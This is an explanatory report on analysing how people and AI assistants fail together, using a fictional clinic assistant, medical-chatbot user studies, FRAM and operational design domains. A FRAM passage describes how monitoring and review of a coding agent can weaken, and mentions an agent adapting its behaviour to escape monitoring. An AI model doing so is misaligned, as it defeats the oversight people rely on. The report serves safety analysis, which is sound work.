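Experts misjudge competence too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a language model's help. Their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on it wrongly. It was right on about 86 per cent of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, and people who use a model that is right so often have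 few chances to learn where it fails.

In a mode error, the person mistakes what the assistant is currently doing or permitted to do. The clinic's assistant carries out routine moves itself but only proposes changes to time-critical visits. A receptionist sees "Mr Lang: Tuesday to Friday" on her screen, takes it for a proposal, and plans to refuse it after lunch. But the assistant has already moved the visit, and Mr Lang has his confirmation. The pause command can also lead to this error. If one receptionist pauses the assistant at noon and goes home, her colleague may assume that it is still sorting the mail.

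*AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, uses the term "mode confusion" for not understanding what an AI system is doing, can do or is supposed to do. This definition includes misjudged competence, but analysts have a practical reason to treat that separately, because the remedies differ. Training in the assistant's limits might help the receptionist who trusts its Portuguese, but it would not help Mr Lang, whose receptionist needed a screen that showed whether the move was proposed or done.

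Finally, the assistant may misread the person's request. A mother writes from her own email address, "Please move Thursday's appointment to next week." She means her son's appointment, but she has one on Thursday as well, and the assistant moves hers. It should have asked which one she meant. Under the clinic's plan, however, it may send only confirmation emails by itself, so a receptionist would have to approve the question before it went out.

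### Guidewords for a single message

HAZOP teams find departures by applying a fixed set of guidewords to each step. In a chemical plant, "no", "more" and "less" might prompt the team to ask what happens if a pipe carries no liquid, too much or too little. The same words can be applied to a message. Suppose the assistant is meant to send the nurse this flag: "Urgent: Anna Weiss has a fever two days after surgery."

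| Guideword | What happens to the flag | What the nurse may believe |
|---|---|---|
| No | No flag appears, because someone has paused the assistant | No patient has an urgent problem |
| More | The flag appears among 30 others, most of them trivial | This is another false alarm |
| Less | The flag mentions the fever but not the surgery | The patient has a cold and can wait |
| Other than | The flag names another patient called Weiss | The patient is fine, since she said so on the telephone |
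| Late | The flag appears at ten past three, after the nurse's second reading | She has seen everything urgent for today |

The late flag would wait almost 19 hours, until ten the next morning. An analyst can then apply the guide words to the patient's message to the assistant. Under "less", the patient leaves out the fever. Under "no", she doesn't write at all, because the last automatic reply convinced her that nobody reads the inbox.

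To use the guidewords, the team has to decide what to compare each message with. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, define most of theirs relative to what the user expects. "Late", for example, means later than expected. This fits breakdowns of interpretation well. Suppose the supplier's specification allows the assistant half an hour to sort each message. A flag that takes 25 minutes meets the specification, but it is late for a nurse who believes that sorting is immediate and that the list at three o'clock is complete.

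Menon and Rainer had five participants apply the guidewords to an assistive robot. The group did not have time to cover every combination, but it identified hazards missing from the usual lists, such as a loss of confidence in the person the robot helps. The participants thought they would not have found some of the hazards without the method, and they considered the discussion after each guideword the most useful part. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that five people without the guidewords would have done worse.

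### Tracing an exchange between person and machine

Analysts apply guidewords to one message at a time, so they also need a way to find all the messages and follow their effects. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers one. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project, here the study of how an AI system might fail its users.

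Larwood and colleagues start from a diagram in which the person and the machine each have a lane showing their activities in order. The activities in each lane form a loop in which the person or machine observes the situation, orients by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The paired loops come from earlier work by LaMonica and others. The loops may run at very different speeds. The clinic's assistant completes its loop every time a message arrives, while the nurse completes one twice a day.

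The analyst then marks every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. Each is an exchange and normally ends at an "observe" step, since the recipient has to take in the information before using it. For example, an urgent flag leaves the assistant's loop and enters the nurse's when she opens the list.

When information goes from machine to person, the analyst first asks how the person intends to use the output, and classifies the answer as use, misuse, abuse or disuse by comparing it with what the designer meant. In the clinic, the nurse uses the flags properly if she reads the flagged messages first and the other clinical ones afterwards. She misuses them if she reads only the flagged messages and treats the rest as safe. A patient abuses them by writing "chest pain", knowing it produces a flag, to be seen sooner about a rash. Disuse means the nurse has stopped looking at the flags.

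The analyst next asks six questions about the machine's behaviour:

| Property | Question | What could happen in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to a typical input? | The assistant misses one urgent message in 50 |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern? | Most of the missed messages come from patients who play down their symptoms |
| Variability | Does the same input always get the same response? | A patient sends her message twice, and the assistant flags only one copy |
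| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | "The dressing feels hot" gets a flag, but "the dressing feels a bit hot" does not |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | A fever that the patient measured and one that she guessed produce identical flags |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the limits of the intended conditions? | The assistant sorts messages in two languages almost at random |

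Accuracy and bias overlap, but Larwood and colleagues keep both because each directs attention to something different. Missing one message in 50 may seem tolerable, but less so if the same few patients wrote all the missed messages.

In the last step, the analyst follows each failure through the diagram, back to its causes and forward to its effects. The way the system is arranged can amplify or dampen a failure. If the assistant re-sorts the inbox every hour and its flags are unstable, a flag that was there at two may be gone by three. The clinic can dampen this by keeping every flag in place until the nurse clears it. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing, because they think it depends too much on the system.

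The demonstration of the method uses an AI system that recommends to air traffic controllers how to adjust the landing sequence. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller and the system each work out where to fit it in. The controller can follow the recommendation or her own plan. The scenario was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

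One failure Larwood and colleagues identify is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in the time she has. The immediate effect is that the system's help is worthless. If this happens repeatedly, she may start to ignore the system, which is disuse, or accept its recommendations without understanding them, which is misuse. They trace the failure back to two possible causes. The data may lie at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, or small changes in the input may keep changing the recommended sequence. Robustness and stability are therefore the properties to work on. The designers could have the system warn the controller when it approaches its limits, although Larwood and colleagues concede that a system may have difficulty detecting this. The airport could also watch for controllers who accept or reject recommendations in unusual patterns.

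Larwood and colleagues state that they invented the AI system and its failures. The example illustrates how to apply the method but does not validate it, because no controller tried the system and nobody compared the results with those of another method or with later events. The questions help an analyst identify possible misunderstandings, but finding out which ones are common requires observing people.

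### A capable model with ordinary users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, one of which described a student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

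The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could each consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

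The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

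By searching the conversations for the names of conditions, Bean and colleagues could see where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition (per cent) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

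The average score fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer. Command R+ had the lowest score alone but the highest in conversation. This reversal may be due to chance, since the margins of error for the conversations overlap, but a buyer who chose a model by the first row could not count on getting the best one for real users.

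To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or when the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with a gallstones scenario who left out the pain's severity, location and frequency. The models also made errors. In one conversation, a model recommended part of an American telephone number and also the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Larwood and colleagues would class this as a failure of stability.

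The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later, which is a sensible precaution but makes the model's answers worse.

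The percentages do not apply to the clinic, because its assistant sorts messages and makes no diagnoses. The participants were also pretending to be ill, and people with real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. But incomplete opening messages are likely to be common wherever people without medical training decide what to mention. If the clinic's staff write the test messages, they will tend to include everything a nurse would want to know, and the assistant will look better than it is.

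The study also examined two cheaper substitutes for human participants. One was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent while participants using it scored below 20 per cent. The other was a second language model that played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated users chose the right action in 57.3 per cent of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent, much more often than people did. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

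Simulated users' scores were inflated, and they were also a poor guide to which scenarios people find hard. For the choice of action, people scored only two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher, and the margin of error was nearly as large as this difference or larger. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the two sets of scores. Simulated users can still help analysts rehearse a scenario, but these results give little reason to treat their success as a forecast of human success.

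### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and some have been trained to ask more questions. The Star reports that OpenAI claims ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it used to, but this figure does not show whether the models ask the right questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

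Three later studies address this issue, but none tested the models with members of the public. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) partly repeated a study by Ramaswamy and others, which had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, rated 51.6 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In that study's exam-style format, the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask for clarification. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this format and as messages like those a patient might write. They attribute the failures to the format. If they are right, a test can make a model look worse than it would be in use by forbidding questions, or better by supplying complete messages.

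*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports another result from the original study. In borderline cases, the recommendations shifted when a relative or friend played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. To test for this, an analyst at the clinic could add "my husband says it's nothing" to the message about the hot dressing.

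When a patient's account is incomplete, doctors ask about the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Models do not reliably ask enough questions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. They obtained about 57 per cent of the available diagnostic information in each of the first two rounds but only 25.7 per cent in the third, when several requested just one or two items before attempting an answer.

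This suggests that the clinic could use a fixed question instead of relying on the assistant's judgement. Whenever a patient asks to move a wound check, ordinary software could ask, "Do you have a fever, or is the wound red, hot or more painful?" It would not move the visit until she answered. This would catch the patient who didn't think the hot dressing was worth mentioning. But it would also create a new loss scenario, in which she takes the automatic question as proof that someone at the clinic is now looking after her.

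### Pressure that builds over several messages

Some misunderstandings develop only as a conversation goes on. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference that April, examined conversations in which the user becomes steadily more upset. The researchers took 298 dialogues from a public collection, on subjects ranging from serious crimes to harmless everyday matters. A language model used each dialogue to write a profile of the user, including their attitudes, typical behaviour and likely goal, and then played that user in a new conversation with a chatbot.

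In half of the new conversations, the simulated user had only the profile to follow. In the other half, the user also went through five emotional stages: introducing a morally difficult situation with some detachment, becoming judgemental, expressing blame or frustration, challenging the chatbot directly, and wearily repeating his position. A separate emotion classifier showed that anger and disgust peaked around the third and fourth messages, after which the tone became neutral. Without the stages, the user's emotions barely changed.

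Doing this with five chatbots produced 2,980 conversations. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each conversation contained at least one breakdown, such as a refusal repeated word for word, advice that contradicted an earlier message, or sympathy that ended in agreement with a bad excuse.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a breakdown, without stages (per cent) | With stages (per cent) |
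|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Cosmo-3B | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Emotional-llama-8B | 96.6 | 97.0 |

The rate rose for every chatbot. It rose by about 12 percentage points for the two that had the lowest rates without stages, while the others' rates were already too high to rise much. Even when the subject was harmless, the rate rose from 84.3 to 93.2 per cent, so the emotional course of a conversation matters as well as its topic.

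The increases are more informative than the levels, because if more than four in five harmless conversations contain a breakdown, the term must cover many minor faults. Three human coders checked 100 of the automatic judgements and, by majority vote, considered 92 appropriate. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was only slight to fair, which Deng and colleagues partly attribute to how few judgements anyone rejected. The chatbots are also old, and the users were simulated. The rates may be quite different with real people, since the simulated patients of Bean and colleagues were a poor guide to real ones.

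Both halves of the experiment used conversations of several messages, so the figures do not measure how much a test with single messages would miss. Such a test would miss some kinds of breakdown, however, because a chatbot can repeat a refusal, contradict an earlier reply or overlook a change in the user's mood only in a longer conversation.

In the clinic, suppose a patient writes on Monday to ask for an earlier wound check because the dressing is uncomfortable. The assistant classifies the message as administrative and drafts a reply saying that no earlier appointment is available, and a receptionist sends it. That afternoon, the patient writes that it is getting worse and asks whether anybody reads these messages. The assistant drafts the same reply, and a busy receptionist sends it. On Tuesday the patient writes, "Fine, leave it." The assistant takes this to mean the request is resolved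 and marks the conversation closed.

Testing the assistant on the last message alone would reveal no fault, since nothing in that message calls for a flag. The analyst therefore has to write the scenario as a sequence and specify what the assistant can see at each point. An assistant that reads each email separately cannot know what the patient wants to leave, but if it reads the whole conversation, the clinic can test whether it recognises that she has given up asking while her wound is getting worse.

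## Breakdowns of coordination

The clinic can fail a patient, as it did on the closed Thursday, even when every command is safe on its own and everyone understands the messages they read. To find such cases in advance, an analyst has to know what coordination requires and which parts of it the assistant would change.

### What working together requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets two criteria for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the halves are working in parallel. The clinic's plan treats the receptionists and the assistant in much the same way, giving each a separate list of tasks. But they all change the same calendar, so each can undo the others' work.

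Participants in a joint activity must be able to predict roughly what the others will do and how long it will take, and to redirect one another when conditions change. They also need common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Common ground lets people be brief. For example, a relay runner who calls "stick" does not have to explain that she is about to put the baton in her teammate's hand. Common ground erodes as a situation develops, because people see different information and interpret it differently, so a team has to keep checking and repairing it.

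*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), an article by much the same group, adds a fourth requirement, the "Basic Compact". This is a usually unspoken agreement to work together, and anyone who accepts it must warn the others before dropping out. A receptionist who has to leave early, for example, tells colleagues. If the assistant loses its connection to the inbox, it may stop sorting messages without warning, and to the nurse it will look as if few have come in.

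### A call that nobody makes

On Monday a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since she started her new tablets, and the assistant flags the message. The nurse reads it at ten and decides that the patient should come in that day. She types "to be seen today" under the message and expects a receptionist to ring, because the receptionists make the appointments. A receptionist sees the note half an hour later. The nurse normally rings patients with symptoms herself, so the receptionist assumes the note is a record of a call she has already made. At three nobody has rung the patient, but the nurse concludes that everything is arranged because she has heard nothing from the front desk.

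Klein and colleagues saw this pattern so often in the incidents they examined that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know that she is supposed to know it, so she doesn't ask, and the first person takes her silence as confirmation. In the clinic this happens in both directions at once, because the receptionist also hears nothing from the nurse.

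One of their cases is a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and changed the route, and the captain and the first air traffic control centre agreed. The next centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers there knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was looking after about 30 other flights, thought the matter was settled. The storms trapped the aircraft, which circled until it ran low on fuel and then had to fly through them to land. Such cases show that the pattern occurs in skilled teams, but they don't show how often it occurs.

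Klein and colleagues describe four steps in the success of a message: the recipient notices it, takes in its contents, understands it and acts on it. Someone may read a message without understanding it or acting on it, though anyone who has acted on it has almost certainly read it. A "read" mark beside the nurse's note would therefore reassure her about the early steps when she needs to know about the last one. Klein and colleagues also doubt that asking people to repeat instructions back would help much, because people tend to do so only when they are already unsure. They think it helps more if the sender explains her purpose. The nurse could write, "The tablets may have lowered her blood pressure and I want to measure it today. Please ring her." The clinic could also add a field for the time of the call, which would stay visibly empty until someone had made it.

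An analyst might class this mistake as a breakdown of interpretation, since clearer wording would have prevented it, but the assistant also removed a conversation between staff. Before, a receptionist read the inbox and took worrying messages to the nurse, and the two agreed at her door who would ring. Now the assistant delivers the message directly. An analyst can look for such losses by asking, for each task the assistant takes over, what else people were doing while they did it.

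### The assistant as a partner

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that designers should build into automation from the start. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can easily change its course when they see a need.

The clinic's assistant gives staff too little control over its actions and too little information about what it will do next. When Thursday had to be closed, the receptionist needed to tell the assistant at nine not to put anyone into that day. Her only command was to pause it, which would also have stopped it from sorting urgent messages. She also couldn't see the moves it was about to make. An instruction to block a single day would have solved the problem when she learned of the nurse's absence, two hours before she closed the day in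 the calendar.

*Ten Challenges* describes a less obvious fault, using an example from aviation. When ice forms on a wing, the autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it can no longer compensate, the crew has to take over a badly disturbed aircraft with no preparation. In a busy month, the assistant could similarly keep moving visits into later slots, each time within its permissions, without the receptionists learning of any difficulty. Once no free slots remained within seven days, 20 patients whose visits could not be moved would appear in the receptionists' queue on the same morning.

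Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold, the usual solution, will go off too early or too late if the threshold ignores the circumstances. Signals also take time to attend to, and the receptionists would soon ignore an announcement of every move. A small counter of the free slots left in the coming week might be enough, because the receptionists could glance at it whenever they wanted.

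In 2004 the same researchers thought that no automation then in sight could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They compared a future machine partner to a young child or a novice who takes language literally and misses nuance. Language models now understand nuance far better, so this part of the comparison is less apt. In the clinic, the assistant is limited more by what it can perceive. It can see an inbox and a calendar, but it cannot overhear that the nurse will be away on Thursday.

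### How ordinary variation adds up

A handover involves two parties, but a patient's path through care usually involves more. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel presented in a 2012 book, is a method for analyzing these longer paths. It describes work as a set of activities, called functions, and examines what happens when several of them vary at the same time, each within its acceptable range. "Resonance" refers to variations that reinforce one another.

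Carlucci and colleagues, who applied FRAM to the coding agent as well as STPA, list six aspects by which an analyst describes a function. For the assistant's function "to move a visit", they could look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The patient's written request |
| Output | The result | A new date in the calendar and a confirmation |
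| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | No clinician has marked the visit time-critical |
| Resource | What it uses up | Free slots with the same clinician |
| Control | What regulates it | The manager's limit of seven days |
| Time | Constraints on when it happens | The original visit is still to come |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as a different aspect of the other. For example, the output of the doctor's function "to mark urgent visits" is the precondition in the table, and the output of the manager's function "to set permissions" is the control. The analyst then asks how much each output varies in its timing and in how well it meets the needs of the functions that depend on it.

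Suppose a doctor prescribes a new medicine and wants to see the result of a blood test within 21 days. Four functions lie on the path to that result:

| Function | Usual course | Slow but acceptable course |
|---|---|---|
| To book the test (receptionist) | Day 9 | Day 11, when the calendar is full |
| To move the visit (assistant) | No move | Seven days later, when nothing earlier is free |
| To analyse the sample (outside laboratory) | One day | Three days, when there is a backlog |
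| To read the result (doctor) | The same day | Two days later, when she is busy |

The doctor usually has the result on day 10. If all four functions run slowly, she has it on day 23 (11 + 7 + 3 + 2), which is two days too late. If even one runs as usual, she has it by day 21. None of the four people and organisations has exceeded a limit, so retraining any of them would not help.

The couplings also explain why nothing stopped the delay. The doctor reasonably did not mark the visit time-critical, because a test on day 9 leaves 12 days to spare. Without that mark, the assistant was free to move the visit. Several functions then each used some of those 12 days, and nobody could see how many were left.

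FRAM assigns no probabilities, but a rough calculation shows why such coincidences are more common than they seem. Suppose each slow course affects one patient in ten. If the four were independent, they would coincide for one patient in 10,000. But a full calendar, a laboratory backlog and a busy doctor tend to occur together. Suppose a tenth of the patients come during flu season, when each slow course independently affects half of them. All four then coincide for about one patient in 160 over the year, although each still affects only one in ten.

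The clinic could remove the coupling by letting the doctor enter the latest acceptable date for the test. If she enters day 16 and the assistant is not allowed to move the visit past that date, she will have the result by day 21 even if the laboratory is slow and the reading is late.

### Safeguards that weaken in normal use

Carlucci and colleagues modelled their coding agent with six functions. A developer sets the agent a task, the agent writes the code, the company checks the code and merges it into the shared codebase, and a monitoring team reviews what the agent did. In the background, other staff supply the computing infrastructure and write the policies. The decision to merge draws on the most varied information, including the developer's endorsement, the agent's own explanation, the review rules and the monitoring team's risk score. But the monitoring team reviews a session after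 it ends, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use.

From these couplings they derived four ways in which sound safeguards could weaken without any of them failing.

The safeguards may loosen together because the people who write the policies influence the developer, the agent, the review and the monitoring. Over several months, they grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alarms that have never caught a real problem, while the review rules stay the same even as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is defensible, but they all respond to the same pressures. If three independent checks each miss one problem in ten, one problem in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the checks are still independent but each loosens until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get past.

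The company tunes its monitoring to the old model's behaviour, so a new model can make that monitoring out of date overnight. The clinic faces this problem a few times a year, and its receptionists do the monitoring. Suppose they have learned to check whether the assistant has confused relatives who share an email address. If the supplier then installs a model that keeps relatives apart but misreads dates written in the American order, the receptionists will still be checking for the old mistake.

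The agent's work may also become the standard by which people judge the agent. It reads the existing codebase before adding to it, and over time it will have written a growing share of that code, including the tests. Any systematic bias then ends up in the tests that should detect it. At the clinic, a new receptionist would learn how to answer patients by reading old replies. If the assistant had drafted most of them and never asked about symptoms, she would think this is how the clinic answers patients.

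Finally, the agent's explanation may influence the reviewer. She reads it before or alongside the code, and then checks whether the code does what the explanation says instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The clinic could counter the same effect by showing the receptionist the patient's message first and the assistant's draft only after she has decided what the patient needs, though this would slow her down with every message.

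As with their loss scenarios, the researchers had help from a language model and did not observe any of these patterns at a company. They also report dropping two candidates. One involved stolen data and was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other was a matter of ordinary software quality management. Rejecting these two makes the remaining four more credible as things to look for, but does not confirm them.

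Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM is meant for work as done, or how people actually carry out a task, which analysts learn by watching them. They had only public documents, which describe work as imagined, or how the task is supposed to go. An analyst at the clinic can watch the receptionists, but only before the assistant arrives, so part of her model would still describe work as imagined.

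FRAM's other limit is its assumption that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to escape monitoring would violate this assumption, and so would a patient who claims "chest pain" after learning that it gets a quick answer.

FRAM normally treats technical functions as steady and people as variable. Carlucci and colleagues had to depart from this and model the coding agent's variation too, because a coding agent varies as much as a person does, and at machine speed.

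### Measuring the pair as the work gets harder

An analyst can use these methods to find where a person and an assistant may fail together, but measuring how well they work together requires testing them as a pair. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes how to measure the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge increases. If evaluators arrange the cases by difficulty, they can see whether performance declines gradually or collapses, and estimate how the pair would handle untested cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the researchers began this programme in 2020, mainly with medicine and defence in mind.

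Imagine that the clinic asks nurses to pick out the urgent messages from a test inbox, with and without the assistant's labels. The figures are invented:

| Kind of urgent message | Share of urgent messages (per cent) | Found by nurse alone (per cent) | Found by nurse with assistant (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient states the symptom plainly | 80 | 90 | 98 |
| The patient mentions it in passing | 15 | 80 | 85 |
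| The patient plays it down, and the assistant labels the message "routine" | 5 | 70 | 40 |

On average, the nurses find about 93 per cent of the urgent messages with the assistant and 87.5 per cent without it. But the last row shows that the assistant makes them much worse at the messages where the patient most depends on the nurses, which a buyer who saw only the averages would not know.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report an experiment comparing three ways of using AI to help nurses assess whether patients were deteriorating. The support improved the nurses' judgements when the AI's predictions were right and worsened them when the predictions were misleading. TDAI's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) calls the study one of the largest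 of its kind with human participants. This description is not independent, because Morey and Rayo are affiliated with TDAI, a data analytics institute at Ohio State.

The result matters for any plan that relies on a person to catch an assistant's mistakes. The experiment suggests that a nurse who overlooks one urgent message in ten when working alone may overlook a larger share of those the assistant has mislabelled, because the wrong label influences her too. The clinic would have to measure how many of these she catches with the label in front of her.

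The estimate for untested cases is the method's less certain part. It requires ranking cases by difficulty, but a message that is hard for the nurse may be easy for the assistant, or the reverse. It also requires new cases to resemble the hardest tested ones. A curve drawn from messages in which patients play down their symptoms is little help in predicting what will happen when the first voice recording arrives.

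### Failures that set off others

Some breakdowns may cause further ones. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) reviewed research from medicine, journalism, education, management and defence. They sorted the problems into six groups (misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI) and proposed how problems in one group lead to problems in another. In the clinic, for example, a receptionist with too many drafts to check could start to skim them and rely on the assistant. After a year she is too out of practice to notice a bad draft, and when one causes harm, nobody is sure whether she or the supplier is responsible.

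Every step sounds plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues concede that the strength and direction of the links are "largely untested". The works they cite give very uneven support.

One of the better supported links is between a remedy and a new problem it creates. Designers can make people think before they see or accept an AI's advice, as the clinic would by hiding the draft at first. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showing that such measures can reduce excessive reliance, but add that they can also increase workload and frustration. Experiments, including a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, also support the claim that people who supervise automation lose track of what is going on. But this work concerns older automation, and Ahmed and colleagues extend it by argument to people who oversee many AI agents at once.

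Ahmed and colleagues support the link from mental burden to misplaced trust mainly with works that discuss or summarise other research, such as a review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti. For the loss of skill, they cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues of how data scientists perceive automated AI, but perceptions cannot establish that anyone's skills declined. The link from unclear responsibility to helplessness relies on a discussion of AI in company boardrooms. They cite research on adolescents for the idea that exhausted workers hand more to the AI and become more dependent on it, a link they call "proposed".

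Evidence for each link would not establish the whole chain, because data scientists, adolescents and receptionists may react differently. An analyst can use the chain as a source of scenarios and test its links one at a time. The first link is easy to test. The clinic could give its receptionists 20 drafts on one day and 90 on another, hide the same number of similar errors in each batch, and count how many they catch. If they catch as many in both batches, heavy checking has not made them careless, at least within a single day.

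## Describing the conditions of real use

The clinic's problems tend to occur at particular times, such as the morning after a public holiday, the day before heavy snow or a busy week in flu season. An analyst who thinks of these times one by one can't tell which ones she has forgotten. Writing down the conditions the assistant is meant to work in and comparing them with those it will encounter helps her find what she missed.

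### The operational design domain

Early in development, engineers of automated cars describe the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD), and derive their tests from that description. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions limits on environment, geography, time of day and traffic.

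*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) specifies how to write an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive. The conditions fall into three groups: fixed surroundings such as lanes and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and moving things such as traffic. The limits have to be measurable. If a car can handle only light rain, its ODD should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. One limit may also depend on another. For example, a car's top speed might be 70 kilometres an hour on dry days and 40 in the rain.

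A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to handle. ISO calls the conditions in the place where it will drive the target operational domain. ISO 34503 is inconsistent about which is usually larger, but it states that no practical ODD covers everything that can happen in that place. The car therefore has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD and fall back on something safe, such as stopping or handing over to a driver. Guidance from the University of York adds that developers who cannot show that a vehicle is safe within its ODD may have to narrow the ODD.

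### A description for the clinic

Engineers can measure rain and lane widths, but the assistant's surroundings consist largely of what people write. The clinic can still state a good deal about them. The limits below are invented:

| Condition | The assistant is meant to work when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Patients write about themselves or their children | The manager answers lawyers, insurers and others |
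| Tasks | The message needs sorting, an administrative reply or a new date | A member of staff handles the request |
| Languages | The message is in written English | The nurse gets other languages, photographs and recordings |
| Permissions | The visit is routine and moves by seven days at most | A receptionist decides |
| Connected tools | The inbox and the calendar both respond | A warning appears on every screen |
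| Workload | At most 200 messages arrive in a day, or 120 if only one receptionist is in | The assistant goes on sorting but stops moving visits |
| Interruptions | Nobody has left a calendar change half finished | The assistant leaves that day alone |
| Missing or stale data | The sender matches one patient, and the calendar shows all staff absences | A receptionist checks |
| Time of day | The nurse will read flagged messages within a day | An automatic reply gives the emergency number |
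| Foreseeable misuse | Patients report emergencies by email, and receptionists approve changes in batches | No fallback, since the design has to cope with both |

According to the table, a message that arrives just after three on Friday waits 67 hours for the nurse's next reading, so the description fails to cover weekends.

ISO 34503 requires conditions that the system can check while running. Ordinary software can count messages and detect that the calendar has stopped responding. But nothing can check that the calendar shows all staff absences, and on the closed Thursday it did not show them all. The clinic could instead require that the calendar responded within the last minute, which software can check, but a calendar that responds promptly can still be wrong.

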